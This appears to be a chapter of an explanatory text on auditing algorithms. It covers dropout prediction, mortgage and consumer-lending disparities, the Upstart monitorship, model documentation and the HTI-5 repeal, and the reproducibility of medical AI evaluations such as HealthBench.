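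The benefit was uncertain even though the predictions were informative. About 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The department had also chosen the right target variable, unlike the developer of the hospital care algorithm, because graduation was exactly the outcome it cared about. But a school can use a prediction only to identify whom to help. Out of 100 students labelled high-risk, a little over 30 would not graduate on time, and to raise the group's rate by five percentage points the school would have to change the outcome for about five of them. It would need tutors, counsellors and some idea of what was going wrong for each student, and the score provides none of these.

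Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within a school, test scores and other individual facts added little to the prediction. The researchers calculate that targeting help by school and district would have raised graduation at least as much as using individual scores. This assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If some help suits only certain students, such as those who have begun to miss classes, individual information would be more useful than the calculation suggests.

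The department withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023. In a letter to school districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) said it wanted to explore data tools that met schools' current needs, but did not mention race or false alarms.

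## Why do audits of lending reach different answers with different data?

The two Wisconsin findings differed because the analysts measured errors differently, but two prominent analyses of US mortgages differ mainly because one team had more information from the same records. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most US lenders must report each mortgage application to the government, including the applicant's race and income and the lender's decision. The government publishes these records but removes credit scores, which summarise how reliably people have repaid past debts, because the scores could help someone identify an applicant.

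### Two analyses of the same records

Martinez (2021) used the public version of the data for The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*. From more than 17 million records for 2019, Martinez kept 2.4 million applications for conventional loans (those that no government agency insures) from people buying a home to live in. The analysis used logistic regression to estimate how much each of 17 factors changed the odds of a refusal while the others stayed fixed. The factors included race, income, the debt-to-income ratio and the loan-to-value ratio (borrowing as a share of the property's value). Lenders had dismissed earlier analyses for leaving out these two ratios, which only became public in 2019.

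The odds of refusal (refusals divided by approvals) were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for white applicants who were similar on the other factors. They were 1.7 times as high for Native American applicants, 1.5 times for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 times for Latino applicants. If lenders refuse 8% of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 means that they refuse 13.5% of similar Black applicants, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. If they refuse 5% of white applicants, the gap is 3.7 points.

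The industry replied that the analysis still lacked credit scores. The Mortgage Bankers Association argued in MBA NewsLink's *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* that disparities in these records alone are not enough to judge whether lending is fair. Fairway, one of seven lenders with especially wide disparities, told The Markup that its own analysis, which nobody outside the company could check, controlled for credit and found no significant disparity.

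Three Federal Reserve economists did have the scores. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used the confidential version of the records and found that lenders refused minority applicants only 1–2 points more often than comparable white applicants. The 2024 working paper by Bhutta and colleagues shows how the gap between Black and white applicants shrank as they added information. The figures come from about 9.7 million applications in 2018 and 2019:

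| Factors held constant | Gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points |
| Type and size of loan, income, county, month, any co-applicant | 8.4 points |
| The same, plus credit score | 5.0 points |
| The same, plus debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios | 3.2 points |
| The same, plus which lender it was | 2.7 points |

The economists based their main result on the nearly 9 million applications that had gone through an automated underwriting system. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, which buy or insure most US mortgages, each run such a system to recommend whether a lender should approve a loan. Among these applications, the gap was 9.1 points with nothing held constant, 4.3 points when applicants had the same recommendation, and 2.0 points with everything held constant.

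Martinez had the two ratios but not the score, and the table has no row for that combination. The gaps of 3.7 and 5.5 points calculated above both fall between the table's second and fourth rows, roughly where we would expect them with those data. The comparison is rough because Bhutta and colleagues also included refinancing and government-backed loans, but the two studies conflict much less than their headlines suggest.

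### How a missing score can create a gap, and hide one

Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with high credit scores and 50% of those with low scores, whichever group they belong to. In group A, 80% of applicants have high scores, compared with 50% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 800 applicants, 720 approved | 500 applicants, 450 approved |
| Low score | 200 applicants, 100 approved | 500 applicants, 250 approved |
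| All | 1,000 applicants, 820 approved (82%) | 1,000 applicants, 700 approved (70%) |

An auditor without applicants' credit scores finds a 12-point gap in approval rates between the groups, while one who has the scores can compare applicants with similar scores and finds no gap. Statisticians call the credit score an omitted variable in the first analysis, because it affects approval and differs between the groups but was left out.

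The second auditor can also be wrong if the score is less accurate for group B. Suppose that 150 of group B's low scorers are as likely to repay as the high scorers, but have low scores because they have borrowed little and their files are nearly empty. With accurate scores, group B would have 650 high scorers and 350 low scorers, and the lender would approve 585 + 175 = 760 applicants from the group. Half of the 12-point gap therefore comes from errors in the score, but a comparison within score bands would still show no gap.

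An accurate credit score can also carry forward earlier harm. Someone who loses a job through discrimination may miss payments, and their lower score then correctly predicts a higher risk. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge both problems but deliberately leave them out of their estimate, counting only disparate treatment as discrimination. That definition is sensible for deciding whether underwriters are biased, but a 2-point gap measured that way cannot show that credit scoring is fair.

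### What explains the last two points?

The economists doubt that discrimination explains all of the remaining 2 points. The automated systems cannot use race or neighbourhood, yet among applicants who looked the same in the records, they were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants. The systems must have been using information that the economists could not see, such as the applicant's cash reserves.

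Bhutta and colleagues also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how strict they were with white applicants. The strictest lenders tended to have the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the most lenient had gaps close to zero. This would happen if minority applicants more often fell short of some requirement that the records do not include.

The explanation works less well for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The automated systems treated them almost exactly like similar white applicants, but lenders refused them 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points more often, respectively. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or information they could not verify. In a separate survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to say processing delays had forced them to redo paperwork. A lender that gives some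 applicants less help with their forms could later refuse them for a reason that looks neutral in the records.

The gap of 2 percentage points is an average, and at least ten of the 100 largest lenders had unexplained gaps of 4 points or more. Even a 2-point gap amounts to roughly 13,500 refusals in two years, because the sample includes about 676,000 applications from Black applicants.

### When nobody has recorded race

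All these estimates depend on knowing each applicant's race. Mortgage lenders have to ask for it, but it was missing from 13% of the applications in the economists' main sample. For most other consumer loans, US rules generally bar lenders from asking, so auditors have to guess each applicant's race.

The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with census figures on where people live:

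probability of a race = (share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of that race who live in the area) ÷ (the same product added up over all races)

Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. The applicant's area is home to four in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching area figure gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for Black and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 0.4), or 86%.

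If the auditor then treats everyone with a probability above 50% as Black, some people end up in the wrong group. These errors can hide part of a disparity, as neighbourhood figures probably did for the Dutch students, but they can also exaggerate it. For example, two areas might have 500 applicants each, with 400 Black and 100 white applicants in the first, and 100 Black and 400 white applicants in the second. If surnames don't help predict race, the auditor labels everyone in the first area Black and everyone in the second white.

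| What the lender does | Real approval rates | Rates by inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 60% of Black and 80% of white applicants in both areas | Black 60%, white 80% (gap of 20 points) | Black 64%, white 76% (gap of 12 points) |
| Approves 60% in the mostly Black area and 80% in the mostly white area, whatever the applicant's race | Black 64%, white 76% (gap of 12 points) | Black 60%, white 80% (gap of 20 points) |

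The auditor could instead use the probabilities as weights, counting each person in the first area as 80% Black and 20% white. That would give the correct 12 points for the second lender, but it would shrink the first lender's 20 points to about 7. Which method is better depends on why the lender's decisions differ, which is usually what the auditor is trying to find out. A sample of applicants who have stated their own race would help settle the question.

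### Searching for a less discriminatory model

In a disparate impact case, the reasons for a gap are only part of the question. The traditional US test, which federal credit regulators abandoned in 2026, has three steps:

1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, could another model serve that need with less harm?

A model that passes the third step is called a less discriminatory alternative. Such models can exist because two models may be about equally accurate overall but misjudge different people. For instance, one might rely heavily on the length of an applicant's credit history and the other on recent payments.

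To find a lending model with a smaller gap between groups, an auditor has to train new models and test how well they predict repayment. That takes the lender's past applications, the loans' outcomes and the code that turns them into a model. With only query access, or even a copy of the finished model, the auditor could measure the existing gap but not show that the lender could have avoided it.

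Recent theory helps define what a search for less discriminatory lending models can prove. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed a method for linear models, which add up weighted factors. It either produces a less discriminatory model that performs as well or proves that no such linear model exists. That proof is valuable to a lender, but it does not rule out a more complicated alternative. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) point out that an alternative may look better on the data used to find it and then do worse on new applicants. They conclude that no purely numerical definition is adequate and that the law has to rely on a judgment of what is reasonable.

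### The Upstart monitorship

The central dispute in the most detailed public audit of a lending model was over what counts as reasonable. The audit examined Upstart, whose platform uses machine learning to assess and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model considers where applicants studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges with many Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed the finding, but in December it agreed to an outside monitor. Under the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) also signed, the law firm Relman Colfax became the monitor.

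Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, describes two changes Upstart made before the testing began. Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race, but could not rule out that a combination of inputs acted as one.

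The monitor found that Upstart approved Black applicants less often. It compared approval rates without holding credit risk constant, whereas Bhutta and colleagues held it constant. The monitor chose this method because even a legitimate measure of risk might have a less harmful substitute, and an auditor who controls for that measure at the start would never look for one. It searched for substitutes when the ratio of approval rates fell below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.80.

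The monitor found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below its threshold for further review. Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the parties' joint announcement, simplifies this result by stating that the monitor found no pricing disparities.

The search itself appears in the third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022). The team tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, adjusted the settings that control training, and retrained the model each time. For every version it calculated the disparities and Upstart's own measure of error, on which lower is better. Two of the candidates illustrate the trade-off:

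| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants | Improved | Improved more, with every tested group at 0.90 or above |
| Loans that applicants accept | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

The monitor judged that Model 2 would probably have been a viable alternative and that Model 4 went too far. Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended a method for future versions instead of a particular model. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but rejected the rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough.

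Both sides measured error by dividing past loans into parts, training on all but one part and testing on the one left out, in rotation. Here is an invented example in which the alternative is slightly worse every time:

| Error on each part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative | 485 | 495 | 505 | 515 | 525 | 505 |

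The monitor judges the alternative model by how much the current model's results vary. The current model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the monitor treats anything between 493 and 507 as normal, and the alternative passes at 505. The monitor argues that a company willing to launch a model with that much uncertainty can't call a 5-point difference unacceptable. Upstart instead compares the two models part by part, like the paired tests of loan applications. The alternative fails this comparison because it is worse by 5 points on every part.

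Upstart has the better test of whether the alternative model is less accurate. But the legal question is whether the loss of accuracy matters to the business, and with enough loans a paired comparison can detect a loss too small to matter. The monitor warns that lenders may rarely adopt an alternative if it must exactly match the current model's accuracy, because they have already tuned the current model to be as accurate as possible.

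The monitor's rule also has a weakness, because the width of the range depends on how much testing the company does. With five test results, the range was 10 points either side. The monitor calculated that 15 results would narrow it to about 5, so Model 2, at 4.8, would only just pass. A lender could avoid this problem by fixing a tolerance in advance, based on what it already accepts elsewhere. According to the monitor, some lenders do this, for example by rejecting any alternative that performs more than 5% worse on a standard measure of accuracy.

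It is also uncertain how much the extra error would have cost. A 3.6% fall in profit would matter to most investors, and Upstart depends on money from investors and banks. But the estimate assumes that the current model's predictions are correct, and the monitor's tests suggested that it overestimated defaults. Model 2 predicted who would default just as well as the current model. In another test, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitor admits that this test had a form of leakage, because it had used some of the later loans to choose the alternative's variables.

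Even with this much access, the monitor had no repayment data for applicants Upstart had turned down. If the model had wrongly rejected reliable borrowers, the records would not show it, and a new model trained on the same loans could repeat the mistake.

Upstart proposed its own alternative and expected it to reduce the approval gap substantially, but the monitor did not validate it. The company planned to use its new search technique for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor concedes that a court might side with Upstart on accuracy.

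### Apple Card and Earnest

Regulators can demand records that companies would not publish, but their conclusions still depend on which comparison they make. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, set credit limits that discriminated against women. The post went viral, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation. The department reviewed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021).

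That is much stronger evidence than a handful of couples comparing their credit limits online. But the department found that women and men with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes, according to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*. Like the mortgage economists' result, this doesn't show whether the characteristics themselves put one group at a disadvantage. A woman whose household's loans have always been in her husband's name may have a thin credit file, and this comparison would match her with men whose files are equally thin. Banking Dive reports that the department criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency, and the companies dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

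Massachusetts reached the opposite result with Earnest, a student loan company that agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations that its underwriting harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* includes among the allegations that Earnest used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who fail to repay their loans. An applicant with a good record could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) adds that Earnest used "knockout rules" to reject some applicants early in the process.

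The investigators also examined how staff overrode the models. The National Law Review reports allegations that the company lacked proper oversight of both the models and the overrides, and failed to test for discriminatory effects. An outsider could not have established this from a file of decisions, because it concerns the company's internal practices.

The Earnest case is nevertheless weaker public evidence about bias than the Upstart reports. It ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations, and the accounts of it don't include approval rates by group. It also doesn't contradict the finding that Upstart's college data were not a close proxy for race. A college's default rate can predict repayment for reasons unrelated to race and still lower the approval rate of Black applicants, if they are more likely than other applicants to have attended colleges with high default rates.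 The settlement requires Earnest to set up a detailed system for governing its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

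## How much can documentation tell an auditor?

Relman Colfax was able to retrain Upstart's lending model, but most people who examine an AI system have to start from its developer's documentation. Good documentation describes what the model predicts, whom it is for and how well it works. An auditor can check each of these claims against decision records or the system's behaviour.

### Model cards and datasheets

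Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a page or two under nine headings:

- model details, such as who built the model, when, and which version this is
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors that may affect performance, such as patient group or type of scanner
- metrics, including any cut-off the developer chose
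- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, meaning results for each group and for combinations such as older women
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) does the same for data. The idea comes from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics. The datasheet is a list of questions about why someone created the data set, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how they share it and who maintains it. One question is whether any records are related. An accurate answer for ChestX-ray14, which has several X-rays of many patients, would warn researchers about leakage.

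The model card has no separate heading for the target variable. The developer of the hospital care algorithm could have filled in all nine headings and described a tool that "identifies high-risk patients" without mentioning that it predicted cost. An auditor should therefore ask explicitly for the target variable.

### Turning a card into tests

Suppose a hospital buys a score that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. An auditor has the model card, the hospital's records of 10,000 discharges from its medical wards, and insurance claims that show later stays at other hospitals.

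| What the developer states in the card | How the auditor checks it | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: to help nurses choose whom to phone after discharge | Compare the scores with the log of calls, and ask staff how they use them | Nurses phone most of the flagged patients |
| Population: adults on medical wards | List the age and ward of everyone with a score | The hospital also scores 2,000 surgical patients |
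| Target variable: an unplanned return to the same hospital within 30 days | Work out the outcome again from the records, and look for stays elsewhere | 1,200 medical patients returned, and another 300 went to a different hospital |
| Performance: flags 60% of patients who return, and 30% of flagged patients return | Count flags and returns | It flagged 2,400 patients, including 720 of the 1,200 who returned, so both figures are right |
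| Groups: works equally well for patients who live near the hospital and far from it | Repeat the count for each group | 60% in both groups |

The performance figures are fairly reliable. With 1,200 returning patients, the 95% margin of error on the 60% figure is about 2.8 percentage points. A small hospital with 100 returning patients would have a margin of 9.6 points, so it could not rule out a true figure of 51%.

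The problem is that the target does not fit the purpose. A nurse's call is meant to help anyone who may fall ill again, wherever the ambulance takes them, but the developer counted only patients who came back to the same hospital. The auditor can notice this by reading the card. Measuring the harm takes the insurance claims:

| | Live near | Live far away | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to the same hospital | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
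| Of these, flagged | 600 | 120 | 720 |
| Went to another hospital | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Share flagged, by the card's target | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share flagged, counting any hospital | 58% | 38% | 52% |

The developer's claim of equal performance is true for the outcome the developer chose, but the score misses most of the distant patients who need help.

Suppose that 120 of the surgical patients returned and the score had flagged only 36 of them, or 30%. The developer never claimed that the score worked for surgical patients, so the hospital is responsible for using it on them. Without a card, the developer and the hospital could each blame the other.

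The auditor could run these tests only because the card was specific. If the developer had written that the score was "highly accurate", the auditor would have had nothing to compare with the records. An AUC alone would have been better, but the auditor could not have worked out from it what share of returning patients the score should flag at the hospital's cut-off.

### How complete are real documents?

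In 2022, before federal rules required such documentation, Lu, Callahan and colleagues examined Epic's documentation for 12 of its prediction models. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, they combined 15 published guidelines into 220 items and checked the documentation for each one. The median model's documentation covered 39% of the applicable items.

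No single guideline asks for all 220 items, so 39% is not as bad as it sounds. Which items were missing matters more. Epic usually defined the outcome, gave an AUC and described the intended use. It was much less likely to give results by race, sex or age, and it rarely reported calibration or tests at outside hospitals. A hospital could therefore learn what a model was for, but often not whether the model worked equally well for all the hospital's patients.

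Public documentation is also sparse for federally reviewed medical devices. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025), in *npj Digital Medicine*, scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices reviewed by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Over half of the summaries gave no performance figure, and nearly half reported no clinical study. Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after the FDA issued guidance in 2021. The FDA receives far more information than it publishes, so these scores measure what outsiders can learn and are weak evidence of how carefully it reviewed the devices.

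Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and many teacher tools, vary widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of these companies on a 100-point scale. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the fall may reflect changes to the questions. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used the models after release. An auditor who wants to know why a chatbot gives different advice to different patients would need the training data most.

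### Complete documents can still be wrong

Studies like these check whether a statement is present, without testing whether it is true. Epic's documents would have received credit for giving an AUC for the sepsis model, although researchers at the University of Michigan later measured a much lower one. Such a difference can arise even when the developer is honest, because a developer tests a model at the hospitals that supplied its data, using its own definition of when sepsis begins. Another hospital may have different patients and use a different definition.

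Still, the developer writes the documentation and usually has a commercial interest in making the system look good. In a letter to federal health officials, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over what the department calls false claims to healthcare providers.

A document can also accurately describe a model that is no longer in use. Wisconsin fitted new dropout models every year, and Upstart replaced its lending model before the monitor had finished analysing it. An auditor should therefore compare the version and date on the document with those in the decision records before testing anything else.

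Some statements deserve more trust than others. Wisconsin's education department itself calculated that false alarms were far more common for Black students, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. A vendor's assurance that its product is unbiased is much weaker evidence, but buyers often rely on it. In August 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial disparities in their decision tools. According to the California Department of Justice, many answered that they relied on the vendor's assessment, and hospitals generally had little insight into how vendors had built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether bias remained, as it did in the hospital care algorithm.

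Even false documentation is useful to an auditor. If a developer has put a performance figure in writing and the hospital's records show a worse result, the developer has to explain the discrepancy. Without a written figure, the developer can reply that it never promised anything better.

### Thirty-one items for hospital software

Since January 2025, US hospitals have been entitled to more documentation than most buyers of AI. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies medical records software, requires this in a rule called HTI-1. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees ONC, said when it announced the rule that certified software supports care in more than 96% of hospitals (HHS, 2023).

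HTI-1 requires developers to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, lists what they cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
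- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers must describe out-of-scope uses, write the documentation in plain language, and make it available to users within the software. For the invented readmission score, a hospital would have had most of what the auditor needed to begin. An outside researcher would still have needed the hospital's help, because the rule requires developers to give the information to the software's users.

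The rule applied to any predictive tool that a developer supplied as part of a certified product, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*. A hospital that bought a similar tool separately from a company outside the certification programme had no such right to information about it.

### Why the government is removing the requirement

On October 26, 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the 31 items and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. The change takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It ultimately dropped 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it kept its plan to remove the model cards.

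Nonalgorithmic summarises the reasons given in the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and ONC considers algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

ONC had made the argument about use at more length in its proposal, published in the Federal Register in December 2025. It wrote that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background for the cards, and that it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one. The point about clinicians is plausible, but the evidence is weak. ONC cites a letter that software developers sent in April 2025, less than four months after the requirement began. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC supports a different change with developers' own counts of use, such as 66 million medications that Epic's customers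 had reconciled. Developers could presumably also have counted how often people opened model cards, which would have been far better evidence.

ONC also wrote that the expected benefits had not appeared. When it introduced the requirement, it estimated that better sepsis detection alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, reasoning that informed hospitals would choose better models. By the end of 2025, it had found no research showing that the cards had improved anyone's choices. That is a fair criticism of the original estimate, but the cards had been in use for less than a year, which left little time for hospitals to change what they buy and for researchers to measure the result.

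The cost figures do not settle the question either. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the government expects the rule to save $108.1 million a year, worth $1.55 billion today if the savings continue indefinitely. That total covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

Developers argued more convincingly that the requirement was unfair, because it applied to companies with certified software but not to the many others selling similar tools. ONC acknowledged in its proposal that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. A hospital comparing two sepsis alerts might therefore have had 31 items of information about one and only a brochure about the other. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the developers, welcomed the final rule in general terms.

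### Who the cards were for

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the cards are mainly for hospital procurement, governance and safety teams, not bedside clinicians. These teams decide whether to buy a tool and later check whether it does what the vendor promised. If the commenters are right, the number of clinicians who open a card during care is a poor measure of its value, because one careful reading by a purchasing committee could affect thousands of patients.

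There is some evidence that such readers want documentation. The California letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This is weak evidence, because the respondents were members of a coalition that promotes responsible AI, and people can call a document important without reading it. The coalition's model cards, which 36 health systems had begun to use, are better evidence that hospitals want the information.

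California also argues that if providers struggle with the cards, the government should improve them. That seems the more natural response to a badly designed document, especially since the cards may help hospitals comply with federal anti-discrimination rules, which require healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs. Hospitals will still have that duty after December 28, but developers will no longer have to supply the 31 items under the certification programme.

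FDA review may not provide the missing information either. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision tools in records software fall outside the agency's device review. The public summaries for the tools it does review are usually sparse.

Developers may keep supplying the cards voluntarily, at least for a while, because they have already written them. TechTarget reports that WEDI, a health technology industry group, opposed changes to the requirements for decision tools and warned that developers may gradually drop features that certification no longer requires. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. Large hospital systems probably have enough bargaining power to insist on this, but a small rural hospital may not. Any hospital can save copies of its current cards before the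 rule changes, so a later auditor can see what the developer claimed when the hospital was using the tool.

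## Can an outsider repeat the tests a developer reports?

A model card may state that a model answered 85% of medical questions correctly. To check that figure, an outsider needs the evaluation protocol, because every part of it can change the result:

| Part of the protocol | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Test cases, and the rule for choosing them | A set without blurred X-rays is easier than a set with them |
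| Instructions to the model | A model told to answer in one sentence may leave out a warning that would have earned points |
| Model version | The developer may have updated the product since the test |
| Sampling settings, such as the number of attempts | A model that gets a case right nine times in ten gets it right five times in a row only 59% of the time |
| Scoring rules | A lenient grader gives the same answers higher marks |
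| Analysis code | If 720 of 1,000 answers are right and 100 are unreadable, the score is 72% when unreadable answers count as wrong and 80% when the code drops them |

Written descriptions often omit details that an outsider needs to repeat a test. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes a review of 28 studies that used one database of critical-care patients to predict deaths. The reviewers tried to rebuild each study's sample from its description. For more than half of the studies, the rebuilt sample differed in size from the original by over 25%, because the descriptions were unclear about which patients to include.

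A protocol should also state what counts as a pass. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to claims that a system keeps working when conditions change. Such a claim must specify the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the minimum acceptable result before anyone can judge the evidence for it.

### Google's breast cancer model

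In January 2020 a Google team led by Scott McKinney reported in *Nature* that in some settings its model outperformed radiologists at finding breast cancer in screening mammograms. The team did not release its training code, saying the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that nobody could rebuild the model from the developers' paper alone. For one of the model's three neural networks, the paper gave only one of the training settings the critics listed, the number of examples processed at a time. It also didn't describe the random changes the team made to the images during training, which can considerably affect performance.

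McKinney and six colleagues replied to Haibe-Kains and colleagues in the same issue. They published the missing settings in an addendum and pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to the British images, their largest source of data. The American images belonged to a hospital system, so Google could not share them. They wrote that most of the unreleased code handled data and ran the training on Google's computers, and would be of little use to anyone else. They also declined to release the finished model. They argued that people might use it as a medical device without regulatory approval, that attackers might extract information about patients from its parameters, and that developing such technology had to remain commercially sustainable.

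The addendum made it easier to train a similar model, but an outsider could have checked whether the original had beaten the radiologists without training anything. A file with the model's score for each woman, the radiologists' decisions and whether she turned out to have cancer would have been enough to recompute the comparison. The critics had made a similar request, for the model's predictions and the correct labels, in case the images had to stay private. The reply did not answer that request directly, although it urged caution about sharing anything derived from patient data. This was the critics' best point, because a score and a diagnosis reveal much less about a patient than a mammogram does.

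Researchers have since made it easier to test the mammography models that developers do release. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) presents software that runs several of them on a chosen set of images and calculates the same measures for each. But most cancer imaging studies still do not share their code. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 studies, found that 65 (17.5%) offered at least some of their code, either online or on request. The share rose only slightly, from 15.8% for studies up to 2023 to 19% for later ones.

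### HealthBench

HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI published in May 2025, is much easier to repeat. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria for judging a model's reply. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for the individual conversations. OpenAI also added shared "consensus" criteria, but only where most of the reviewing physicians agreed they were relevant, according to *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026).

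Each criterion carries positive or negative points. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each one. The score is then:

score = (points earned − penalties) ÷ all the positive points available

Suppose the criteria for answering a question about chest pain give 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 6 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 4 for plain language, and subtract 8 for recommending a risky drug. A reply that meets the first two criteria but uses jargon and recommends the drug scores (10 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20, or 40%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored HealthBench answers by a different rule, which adds the penalty points to the total available and awards them to replies that avoid the penalty. Under that rule, the same reply would score 16 ÷ 28, or 57%.

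OpenAI released the conversations, the criteria, the instructions to the grader and thousands of physicians' judgements. Outsiders have used these to match its results. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's o3 model on 500 of the conversations and got a score of 61%, consistent with the company's figure.

The physicians' judgements also let outsiders examine the grading. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements from 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had judged one reply on one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in individual physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made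 no difference. Missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation, so better-written conversations would reduce disagreement only a little.

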